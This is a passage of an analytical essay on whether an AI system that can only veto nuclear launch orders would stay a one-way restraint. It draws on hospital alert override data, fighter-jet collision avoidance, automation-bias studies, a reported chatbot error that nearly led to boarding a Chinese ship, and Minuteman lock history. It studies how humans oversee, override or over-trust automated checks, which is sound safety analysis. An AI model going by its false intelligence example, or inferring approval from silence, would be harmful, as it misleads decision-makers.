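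A newer study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares objections of different strengths. It covers 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1% of prescriptions. Warnings, which required doctors to revise the prescription or give a reason for keeping it, stopped 54%. Mandatory objections, which required doctors to revise the prescription, stopped 97%.

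The strength of the objection probably does not explain all of these differences, because the hospital did not assign the levels at random and different levels covered different mistakes. Doctors changed course after 68% of objections to a drug's dose or frequency, but after fewer than 2% of objections that the drug did not suit the condition. They may accept correction of a number more readily than correction of a diagnosis, or the software may have used mostly reminders when the drug did not suit the condition. If the first explanation is right, officers would be more likely to accept that a radar has detected nothing than that an enemy has no motive to attack.

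### When false alarms do not matter

If an alarm is often wrong, people may stop responding to it even when it is right. Researchers call this the "cry-wolf" effect, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) describes as a drop in compliance as false alarms become more common. In medicine, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

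Air traffic controllers get many false alarms. They receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close to each other. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts at American centers for high-altitude traffic were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that 313 of the 315 alerts from a West African system over 11 months were false, partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors.

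Yet *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect in the records of 495 American alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58% across centers. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

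The likely explanation is that controllers could see the aircraft for themselves and used the alert as a backup. Consistent with this, they complied less when a conflict was hard to visualize. Officers at a command center might be able to judge a veto the same way if they can see the sensor data behind it, but missile crews could not, because they see only the order.

### A machine that takes the controls

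Fighter pilots have accepted a much stronger intervention. Three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness. According to Air Force Magazine, the US Air Force tried six warning systems to prevent these crashes. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and unconscious pilots could not respond to them at all. The accident rate per flight hour did not change.

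In 2014 the Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that it did this 1,670 times on 103 test flights without a failure. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

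ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes pilots' initial "fierce resistance" to an automatic recovery system that could save their lives. Engineers responded by measuring how much interference pilots would tolerate. According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground.

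Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked the display's arrows, which move together as the system gets closer to acting. Pilots can still switch the system off.

Auto-GCAS has three design rules, which in order of priority are to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, so the system's main purpose comes last. A nuclear system with the same priorities would put avoiding wrongful vetoes ahead of catching every mistaken launch, which is probably the only ranking commanders would accept.

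But this is weak evidence that commanders would let a machine overrule them. No pilot wants to hit the ground. A veto would oppose an order someone gave deliberately. Auto-GCAS also acts only when the pilot has almost no time left to make a choice, but a veto would have to come earlier so that people had time to check the objection. And Auto-GCAS has a map of the ground, while a veto system has to infer whether an attack is real.

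### What would differ in a nuclear crisis

Vetoes of actual launch orders would be extremely rare, so officers would not have grown tired of them and should be more likely to comply. TechTarget describes a review of hospital blocks that includes one study in which clinicians accepted the blocks well, probably because they seldom met one. But officers who had never seen a real veto might mistake it for a malfunction.

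Vetoes would no longer seem rare if the same system also flagged routine warnings. Around 1980, American officers were holding almost seven routine missile-warning conferences a day. None of those warnings came from an attack, so an objection that there was no attack would have been correct every time. As false warnings reduced their trust in the sensors and correct objections increased their trust in the veto, officers could come to believe that the system's objections were always right and then obey a wrongful veto during a real attack. Peacetime experience would tend to raise both *a* and *b*.

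Training would mostly push operators to disregard an automated stop. Missile crews practice carrying out authenticated orders, so they would probably continue with a launch if their procedures did not mention vetoes. If the procedures required them to stop, the same habit of obedience would lead them to comply, whether or not the veto was right. Officers at the command center would have more information, but the pressure to retaliate at once, which Blair calls "jamming", would encourage them to override the veto.

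Fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake gives an officer a strong reason to accept an automated veto, but fear that the country is about to lose its missiles gives a strong reason to override it. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50% in 1983 and still reported a malfunction. However, he was on duty at a warning center, and nobody had ordered a launch.

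Operators' prior beliefs may matter more than the stakes. The clinicians who received gene-based alerts overrode them mainly when a patient had taken a similar drug before. Officers might likewise override a veto mainly when intelligence already pointed to an attack. False warnings are also most convincing in such a crisis, so officers could be least likely to comply when a correct veto was most needed. If the attack was real, though, their low compliance would also help prevent a mistaken veto from blocking valid orders.

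Officers would also have almost no feedback on how well the system judged launch orders. Doctors and pilots can adjust their trust as they see more alerts, but nuclear crews would have to rely on training and the system's reputation. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. One well-known wrongful veto in an exercise could make officers less willing to obey the system long afterward, because no record of real successes would offset it.

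Finally, the hospital blocks stopped the clinicians who had placed the orders. In a nuclear launch, the president gives the order, but an officer may be the first to see the automated stop. The officer would have to interrupt the president, perhaps with only a minute or two to explain. This probably makes an override more likely, especially if the president sounds certain.

### From a flag to a block

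The table combines the hospital results with the earlier illustration, in which the commander orders a launch on 2% of false warnings and the system objects to 90% of those orders. The last column makes the large assumption that officers and presidents would give way as often as doctors did, so it mainly shows how much compliance matters.

| Veto | Closest hospital measure | How often people gave way | Chance of a mistaken launch |
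|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 0.020 |
| Flag | Reminders in Shanghai, and drug-interaction alerts elsewhere | 1% to 20% | 0.016 to 0.020 |
| Pause | No close equivalent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reconfirmation | Shanghai warnings and the Philadelphia block | 54% to 57% | 0.010 |
| Block | Mandatory level in Shanghai | 97% | 0.003 |

If people dismissed flags as often as doctors do, flags would prevent at most about a fifth of mistaken launches, even with a system that flagged 90% of them. Flags might work better during a launch decision, because they would be rare and the president's advisers could discuss them. The hospital figures are still a reason not to assume that senior people will act on a warning just because it is correct.

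If the launch equipment enforces a pause, operators' obedience matters only if someone can end the pause early. After a presidential order, officers with that power would be under pressure to use it. A short pause that nobody could end early would remove this pressure, but it would also delay every valid order by its full length.

Reconfirmation might produce less compliance than the table suggests. The Philadelphia block was deliberately inconvenient, and some clinicians may have given up because certifying the order was too much trouble. A president who believes missiles are on their way will not be deterred by having to repeat a code. The inconvenience would slow a correct override and do little to expose a mistaken order.

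Demand for an override would be strongest if the system could block a launch outright. Some patients need both of the drugs in the Philadelphia trial, so an absolute block would have been dangerous, and a commander could make the same argument about launch orders. A commander might also switch the system off entirely instead of overriding a single objection. Pilots disabled their early warning systems because of nuisance alarms, and a commander who feared a wrongful veto might disable the automated stop at the start of a crisis, before any false warning had arrived.

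### Reasons, checks and drills

An objection should include a specific reason that officers can check, such as a list of working radars that have detected nothing. Officers could not check a bare statement that an attack warning is 92% likely to be false. The evidence for including a reason is indirect. Controllers complied less when they could not easily picture a conflict, and test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrows on their display helped them anticipate what Auto-GCAS would do.

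Designers could also require a reason from anyone who overrides the system. In Shanghai, however, 97% of the prescriptions for which doctors wrote a reason went ahead. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons for overriding alerts, such as "Will monitor", explained little. A more demanding question might work better. For example, the system could require officers to name the independent sensor that confirms the attack. If there were none, they would have to recognize that the attack was unconfirmed.

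Evidence is mixed on whether an objection works better when a person delivers it. In Shanghai, pharmacists reviewed a small number of prescriptions for which doctors had given reasons, and 63% of those they disapproved did not go ahead. But the pharmacists probably objected to the worst prescriptions, and the pharmacist intervention in Philadelphia succeeded only 14% of the time. An officer who has checked the objection might persuade a president more easily than software could, but the hospital results do not guarantee it.

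Small changes to the system's rules also need testing. After pharmacists in Shanghai revised the dosage rules for one children's nasal spray in April 2024, flagged prescriptions for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Doctors stopped most of these prescriptions, so the new rule may have been an improvement. In a nuclear system, a similar jump in objections after an update could change how officers treat every later objection.

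Drills are probably the most useful measure, if they include both correct and wrongful vetoes. Operators of the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting incorrect automated signals. Horowitz and colleagues report that operators now train on this and similar situations. Seeing Auto-GCAS work also helped test pilots trust it. Neither example shows how much training improves decisions. The students who searched for blurred digits still used their cues poorly after getting feedback on hundreds of images.

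If half the vetoes in drills are wrongful, officers may learn to expect the same of real vetoes. Nobody knows what proportion of real vetoes would be wrongful, so instructors would do better to teach officers how to check the reason for a veto than how much to trust vetoes in general.

Researchers could use the same drills to run the missing experiment. They could randomly assign command teams to a flag, a reconfirmation or a block with an override, simulate both false warnings and real attacks, and record how often each team withdrew its order. Suppose that teams given a flag withdrew 80% of mistaken orders but only 40% of valid ones, as in the earlier illustration. By a standard calculation, about 23 independent decisions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the 30,000 trials needed to show that a system almost never vetoes a valid launch.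 However, officers in an exercise would know that no missiles were coming.

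## Does the system's silence become a go-ahead?

The system's silence can become a go-ahead. If a system objects to most false warnings, people have more reason to believe an attack is real when it examines a warning or order and raises no objection. A veto-only system cannot launch anything, but people can still take its silence as support for a launch.

### How much silence should change a belief

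The illustrative system objects to 90% of false warnings (*v*) and 5% of real attacks (*w*). Suppose officers receive 1,000 warnings, 10 (1%) of them real. On average, the system stays silent on 9.5 of the 10 real attacks and on 99 of the 990 false warnings. So 9.5 of the 108.5 warnings without an objection are real, and silence raises the chance that a warning is real from 1% to about 8.8%.

The general rule uses odds, the chance that the attack is real divided by the chance that it is not. Silence multiplies the odds by (1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*), which here is 0.95/0.1, or 9.5. An objection multiplies them by *w*/*v*, which is 0.05/0.9, or 1/18.

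The last column of the table assumes the system is worse than officers believe. A system that correctly rejected the false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could still miss up to 63% of similar ones. At that miss rate, its silence would multiply the odds that a warning is real by only 1.5.

| Chance of a real attack before the check | After an objection | After silence | After silence, if the system misses 63% of false warnings |
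|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 51% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 60% |

In 1983, Petrov put the chance of a real attack at 50%. If he had also had an automated system that stayed silent, and had trusted its advertised error rates, he would have raised his estimate to 90%, when the evidence might have justified only 60%.

If officers know the system's error rates, they are right to treat its silence as evidence that an attack is real. But mistaken launches could still become more common, because a commander who is more confident after silence will order more launches both in real attacks and on false warnings that the system missed. A government that mainly wants assured retaliation might accept that, but one that installed the veto to prevent mistaken launches would not.

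Officers could also misjudge the odds. Someone who knows that the system catches 90% of false warnings might assume that a warning it passes is 90% likely to be real. That is correct only if the warning was about 50% likely to be real before the system checked it. If it was only 1% likely, the 90% figure is about ten times too high.

A broken system also raises no objections. If the link to the system fails a tenth of the time, whether or not the attack is real, silence multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 5 instead of 9.5. Rechecking the same data every minute adds little, because the system will usually stay silent for the same reason each time. Officers who treated two such silences as independent, each worth a factor of 9.5, would multiply the odds by about 90.

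### The break-even point

Without a veto, the chance of a mistaken launch on a false warning is *h*, or 2% in the illustration. With a block, a mistaken launch happens only if the system misses the false warning and the commander then orders a launch. Let *h*′ be the chance of that order, given a false warning and silence. The chance of a mistaken launch is *h*′(1 − *v*), and the veto's benefit disappears when this equals *h*. That happens when

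*h*′ = *h*/(1 − *v*) = 0.02/0.1 = 20%.

People reject 98% of false warnings when they have no veto system. If they rejected only 80% of the false warnings that the system missed, the veto would prevent nothing.

The real margin is probably smaller. The false warnings that the system misses are likely to be more convincing than average, so *h*′ would exceed 2% even if nobody relied on its silence. If the system misses half the false warnings that fool the commander, *h*′ is already about 10%. If it misses 63% of all false warnings, the break-even point falls to about 3.2%, so a small loss of human vigilance would cancel the benefit.

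Flags have less margin than blocks because people can ignore them. The break-even point would be about 16% if commanders withdrew 80% of flagged mistaken orders, but 5.6% if they withdrew only 20%, which is about the most that the hospital studies suggest. Officers could dismiss the flags they see and still be reassured when no flag appears, so flagging, the mildest form of veto, is the most likely to do net harm.

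If the system checks a warning during the assessment, this saves time, but the president can learn of its silence before deciding. Checking only after the order avoids this, although a president who expects a check may give the order more readily.

### How people behave when an aid stays silent

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an automated aid for the monitoring. An aid that tended to miss problems seemed to affect only reliance, or how the students behaved when it was silent. An aid prone to false alarms affected both reliance and the students' response to alarms, and it hurt their performance more than the miss-prone aid did. By analogy, wrongful vetoes in drills might make officers more skeptical of the system's silence, but also of its objections.

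Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who stops questioning a false warning because the system has not objected would be making an error of omission.

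Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is awkward for a nuclear system, because designers would want it to be as accurate as possible.

Peacetime experience could partly correct the problem. As long as no attack occurs, every warning is false, so every silence is a missed veto. The illustrative system would have stayed silent at about 15 of the 147 threat evaluations that American officers held in the 18 months to June 1980, and officers would have seen that each of those warnings was false. A system that missed only 1% of false warnings would have been silent once or twice, so officers would have had almost no practice in doubting its silence, although that silence would also deserve more weight.

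The best military evidence concerns bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a test that 702 young, university-educated civilians in nine countries had taken in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

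In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets were less prone to this bias and changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help, though they did not test the cause. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to take advice.

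Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But they randomized whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested source was no more reliable than the other. The cadets had no way to know this, and officers told that a veto system had passed thorough tests would be in a similar position.

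The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was most apparent among people with a little knowledge, then leveled off among those with the most. A short briefing might therefore make a president more inclined to trust the system's silence than no briefing would, although nobody has tested this on leaders.

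Neither study measured how people interpret silence. When participants received no recommendation, the researchers told them that their team was unreachable and gave them no chance to revise their answer. A drill could measure *h*′ directly by presenting the same false warning to command teams with a silent checker and to teams with no checker. By a standard calculation, about 47 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 20%. Detecting a rise to 3.2%, the break-even point for the weaker system, would take thousands of decisions.

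### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent case outside nuclear command shows that an unchecked AI error can spread widely. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, September 18, 2026), Lillis and Cohen reported that a false intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

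The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst had asked about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and produced a false conclusion. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command.

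Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources described plans for an armed boarding, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation before anyone boarded the ship.

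The sources were anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one source as saying the episode "almost started a war" and reports that US Central Command did not immediately comment. Days later, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

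This was mainly an error of commission, since the chatbot made a false claim and people believed it. But the report looked like any other, so commanders had no reason to doubt it from its format. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, which he says includes ignoring problems that a system has not flagged. He quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, who says AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

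A separate veto system might not have helped if it had used the same data and a similar model. Officials found the error by checking how the analyst had produced the report. They had time to do this because the target was a ship, but a president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes.

Software that checks itself is already entering conventional targeting. Keating reports that after an American strike hit a school in Iran, probably because of outdated data, Palantir upgraded Maven, its military command software, to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This could catch outdated data, but it could also lead officers to assume that every recommendation has passed a meaningful check.

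A week before CNN's story, Shanahan (2026) argued in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that AI might do more harm by speeding up decisions and "shaping what commanders believe to be true" than by controlling nuclear weapons directly. He had made a similar point in 2025, saying that software that combines many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" in the information leaders use (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

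Shanahan's warning applies to veto-only systems, though he was not discussing them. Even if machines were banned from launching weapons, a machine's output could still help persuade a president to launch.

### Can designers keep silence from becoming approval?

One remedy is to hide the system's silence from decision-makers. This is difficult because anyone who knows that the system reports objections can infer silence when none arrives. Designers could weaken the inference by having the system check only a random half of warnings. The absence of an objection would then multiply the odds by about 1.8 instead of 9.5. But the chance of a mistaken launch would rise from 0.002 to 0.011, before allowing for any change in human behavior. Few commanders would also accept a safeguard that was switched off half the time.

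Alternatively, the system could check the warning early but withhold the result until the president gives an order. The president then could not treat the system's silence as a reason to launch. But a correct objection would arrive later, when officers had less time to investigate it and the president had already committed to a launch.

Reporting only objections is much cheaper. The display would never show a green light or the word "clear", which might make silence less persuasive, although officers could still infer from it that the system had found nothing wrong. But they could not distinguish a silent system from a broken one. A status light would solve this, but it would also confirm that the system had checked and found nothing wrong. Designers could show the light only to technicians, who would have to alert the command center if the system failed.

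Officers could also receive the system's error rates, which would at least discourage them from treating silence as proof. But nobody can measure those rates well, and the cadets' response to claims about testing suggests that officers would trust a precise figure such as 90% more than the evidence supports. A range would be more honest. For example, officers could learn that silence might multiply the odds by anything from 1.5 to 9.5, and practice with cases at both ends. If the figures became public, adversaries would also learn how often the system fails.

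The most promising remedy is to require warning officers to record how likely they think an attack is, and which sensors support that view, before they see anything from the system. They already report their confidence to commanders, so this might add little time. The record would also show later whether the system's silence had changed anyone's mind.

Having the officers judge first would not remove the bias. The participants in both aircraft experiments made their own judgment first, and some still switched to a wrong answer. People who have committed to a judgment may also resist a correct objection. And the system would have to hold back any objection until the officers finished, because otherwise they could infer from the lack of an early one that it would not object. In a case like 1979, that could delay the news that working radars had detected nothing.

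Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs make people think critically about an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This favors a veto system that briefly lists the checks it has run and the ones it cannot run. A message such as "No exercise data found; enemy intent not assessed" is harder to mistake for approval than an empty screen.

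Narrow checks would make such a list easier to write. Suppose a check for exercise data and contradictory sensors caught 30% of false warnings and never objected to a real attack. Its silence would multiply the odds of a real attack by only 1.4, and officers could understand why. But its break-even point would be 2.9%, so officers would have to keep checking almost as carefully as they would without the system.

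## Has the one-way limit held in nuclear devices that can only block?

The limit has held in the narrowest sense, since public records show no American device designed to block a nuclear launch that has gained the power to start one. But the military has found other uses for some of these devices and relaxed other checks because of them. According to one well-documented account, it also left an important lock open for years. These devices compare codes or signals rather than judge warnings, so their history is better evidence of how a military treats a restraint than of how well an AI veto would work.

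### A separate order to enable

In 1961 the US Air Force was preparing to deploy Minuteman, a missile that would sit in an unattended silo and receive commands by cable from an underground launch center. Each squadron would have 50 missiles and five centers. The Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher to examine the missile's safety, and the committee's report survives in Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee* file. The committee found that the existing safety rules mostly governed how people behaved and were not enough for such an automated weapon.

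It recommended a launch-enable system that would keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived by a separate channel. An error in the launch network would then not be enough to fire a missile.

The committee had first considered stationing officers beside every silo to enable the missile by hand. The missile's developers objected that this would double its operating cost over five years and that the officers would be hard to protect from an attack. They also argued that people would relax other precautions once they had the new one. The committee found this argument questionable and called it a matter of procedure and training. To save money and time, it settled for enabling switches inside the launch centers. It acknowledged that the switches, though on a separate channel, would be in the same room as the launch officers.

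The committee also asked for a study of how people respond to repeated false alarms. Its detailed volume refers to security staff and the alarms that detect intruders at the silos, not to missile crews and attack warnings. The "cry-wolf" problem therefore worried nuclear planners early on, but the request contains no data on how officers would treat a veto.

### Votes, inhibits and overrides

Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that a Minuteman launch requires votes from two separate crews. One crew can try to inhibit a launch, but several launch centers together can override that crew. Wiese presents the two votes as protection against a rogue crew, and the override as a way to keep a single crew from blocking an authorized launch.

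According to the 1961 file, an inhibit lets one crew stop a launch that another has begun by mistake or out of disloyalty, but an enemy agent could also use it to keep the missiles on the ground. An appendix calls this the "classical dilemma of command". The designers resolved it in favor of launching by letting a second launch command override an inhibit.

The committee also warned that after an inhibit, crews who had just seen a launch command and its cancellation would be "quite trigger happy" and might react to any message that sounded like an emergency. It recommended that the equipment return to its normal state after a short delay. An AI veto could create the same tension among a president's advisers, so it would need procedures for both objecting and standing down.

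Voting could also protect against a faulty AI checker. Suppose five independent checkers examine each order, and the launch goes ahead if at least two do not object. As in the earlier illustration, each objects to 90% of false warnings and 5% of real attacks.

| Arrangement | Chance of blocking a valid launch | Chance of passing a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 5% | 10% |
| Five independent checkers, any two can pass the order | 0.003% | 8% |
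| Five copies of the same checker | 5% | 10% |

The voting rule almost eliminates wrongful vetoes but barely reduces missed ones, because it was designed to stop a lone objector from preventing a launch. Five copies of the same software would add nothing because they would all make the same mistakes. Even crews are not fully independent. The committee warned against assuming that people in similar surroundings act independently, noting that aircraft hijackings tend to come in spurts.

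### Locks and warhead safety devices

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. According to War on the Rocks, these locks are meant to keep warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage, and to stop anyone who gets hold of a weapon from detonating it. They check whether the user has the code but not whether there is a good reason to use the weapon.

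The warhead's safety switches, called "stronglinks", guard against accidents. Hoover writes in *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* that the unique signal that opens them serves to communicate intent unambiguously. If a stronglink receives the wrong signal, it locks in its safe position. A "weaklink" is a part that the warhead needs in order to detonate but that fails in a fire or crash before the stronglink can.

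The one-way limit is easy to maintain in devices like these because they do so little. A stronglink cannot suggest a target, and no software update can give it that ability.

Some weapons also have an active protection system. According to the Department of Defense, it senses unauthorized attempts to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. This may be the closest existing equivalent to an automated block that nobody can override. But it responds to tampering, not to a president's order. If it activated by mistake, it would disable only that weapon, whereas a wrongful AI veto at the command center could hold back the whole force.

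### The dispute over the zeros

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) claimed that for years launch crews could open the Minuteman locks meant to restrain them, because Strategic Air Command had set the code to all zeros and every crew knew it. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had made sure that the missiles had locks against unauthorized launch. When Blair, who had served in a launch crew in the early 1970s, told him about the code, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

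The House Armed Services Committee later asked the military whether this was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded with documents. A 1973 technical manual gave all zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, according to which the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability".

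That passage matters more than the digits because if the code was already in the launch center, it did not restrain the crew. The denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not count a row of zeros as a code, but it would still not address Blair's main point. Blair campaigned against rapid launch and chose which passages to quote, but the documents still support his account more than they support the denial.

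Blair thought Strategic Air Command worried much less about unauthorized launches than about locks interfering with a wartime order. Discussing the journalist Eric Schlosser's research, Blair (2014) claimed more broadly that the perceived need for usable weapons overrode concerns about their safety.

An AI veto could fail the same way, and the failure would be harder to notice. Anyone in the launch center could see a row of zeros. But if a commander feared wrongful vetoes and had the system's alarm threshold raised until it almost never blocked a launch, the display would look the same as before.

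### A lock that let one officer sleep

In 1977 the Air Force changed the equipment so that crews could enable their missiles only with a code that higher authority would send with the launch order. Blair calls this the first technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch.

Saving money was part of the reason. Under a program called Rivet Save, the Air Force wanted fewer missile officers and let one member of each two-person crew sleep during a shift. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that the program cut the number of crew members by a third. The official history that Blair quotes says the new equipment was needed to prevent an unauthorized launch while one officer slept.

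The developers had warned in 1961 that a new safeguard would lead people to relax old ones. Here the military wanted to relax a human check and added a technical one to compensate. The exchange may still have made an unauthorized launch less likely. By Blair's account, officers had already been sleeping on duty against the rules, and the old lock did not restrain them. A fixed code could also replace part of what a second officer did, because both guarded against a crew acting without authority.

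Replacing human checks with an AI veto would be riskier than adding a veto to them. In the earlier illustration, the commander orders a launch on 2% of false warnings, and the veto cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 2% to 0.2%. Suppose a government then saves money by employing fewer officers to check warnings, and the commander's error rate doubles to 4%. With the veto, the chance of a mistaken launch would be 0.4%, still well below the original 2%. But if the system also misjudges half of the warnings that fool the commander, as in the earlier example of overlap, the veto stops only 45% of mistaken launches. The chance would then be 2.2%, slightly higher than if the government had never installed the veto and had kept the officers.

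### Who could override the machine?

A block amounts to strong advice if the president can override it. Otherwise, some authority over nuclear weapons moves to the people who design and maintain the system.

Neither option is ideal, and the choice depends on the veto's purpose. Blair wanted to constrain a president who might use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and to keep a president from being rushed into retaliation. An objection that the president can override may be enough to prevent rushed retaliation, since a president does not want to retaliate against an attack that is not happening. It would do little to stop a president determined to strike first.

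Supporters of a binding block could argue that it need not take authority away from the president. A president could approve it in a calm period, knowing that a crisis might cloud anyone's judgment, much as someone might hand over their car keys before a party. This is a reasonable argument for binding oneself, but the next president would inherit the block without having chosen it. And no president could specify in advance how the system should treat every possible warning, so the designers' choices would settle the cases nobody had foreseen.

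A president could presumably also order technicians to remove the system, so the block would be binding only until they finished. If removal took a week, the president could regain full control before a planned first strike but not during a missile attack, when a wrongful veto would do the most harm. If removal took two minutes, the technicians would in effect have the power to override the block.

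Another option is to use the machine only to determine when a second person must agree. The president could order a launch alone unless the system flagged the order, in which case a second person, such as the defense secretary, would have to consent. People who could examine the evidence and answer for their choice would then make the final decision. This would end the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. It would also fail if the second person was dead or out of contact, so the rules would have to name substitutes or let the flag expire.

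An appendix to the 1961 file suggested abolishing the inhibit and letting a single crew's launch command expire after a few minutes unless another crew supported it. Nobody could then hold the missiles back indefinitely, and a lone mistaken command would lapse. Designers could likewise make an AI's objection expire after two minutes unless a senior officer upheld it. The system could give a person time to look at the evidence, but it could not stop a launch for long without human support. However, even a two-minute delay might be too long in a fast attack.

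Overriding an AI veto should only remove the block, without giving whoever overrides it any power to launch. The launch should still need a valid presidential order. Under an older set of U.S. Air Force safety rules, commanders could similarly deviate from a specific safety rule in an emergency, but they could not launch a nuclear weapon without an authenticated order.

### What happens when the veto system fails?

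Designers must decide whether a launch can proceed when the veto system breaks down or loses contact. Existing devices differ on this point.

The Fletcher Committee recommended a system that would "fail enabled", meaning that a failure would remove the restraint. If a failure had left the missiles disabled, one explosion could have put ten of them out of action. Warhead safety devices work the opposite way, so a warhead damaged in a fire or crash should become unusable.

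The two choices make sense because the failures have different likely causes. Fires and crashes are usually accidents, and disabling one damaged warhead is a small loss. A missile squadron might lose its communications because an enemy has attacked it, which is when a government that relies on retaliation wants the missiles to work.

An AI veto could fail for either reason. Letting the launch proceed when the veto fails would protect retaliation after an attack, as in the earlier example of a cut link. But an equipment fault might produce a false warning and also disable the system that should have caught it. Suppose this happened in 30% of the false warnings that led to an order. If a failed veto let the launch proceed, the system would stop only 63% of mistaken launches instead of 90%, and the chance of a mistaken launch would rise from 0.002 to 0.0074.

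Operators may not have time to find out which kind of failure has occurred. In 2010 a fault disrupted communications between 50 Minuteman missiles and their five launch centers in Wyoming. Air Force Magazine reported that the crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate it, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. The Air Force said that the missiles' wartime capability was never affected and that there was no danger of an unauthorized launch, because other systems were still available. An AI system might be easier or harder to diagnose than this communications equipment, but a government would be wise to choose the default in advance either way.

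A failure could also pass the decision to someone else. If Minuteman crews stop responding, their missiles can accept a launch order from an aircraft, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. The missiles still need a valid order, so the crews' silence does not launch them. If a veto system failed, its job could pass to a second command post with its own connection to the sensors. Officers there would have to know that the automated check had not been done, so that they did not mistake the system's silence for approval.

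### Who would set the threshold?

Unlike a coded lock, an AI that estimates how likely a warning is to be false needs someone to choose the threshold at which it objects.

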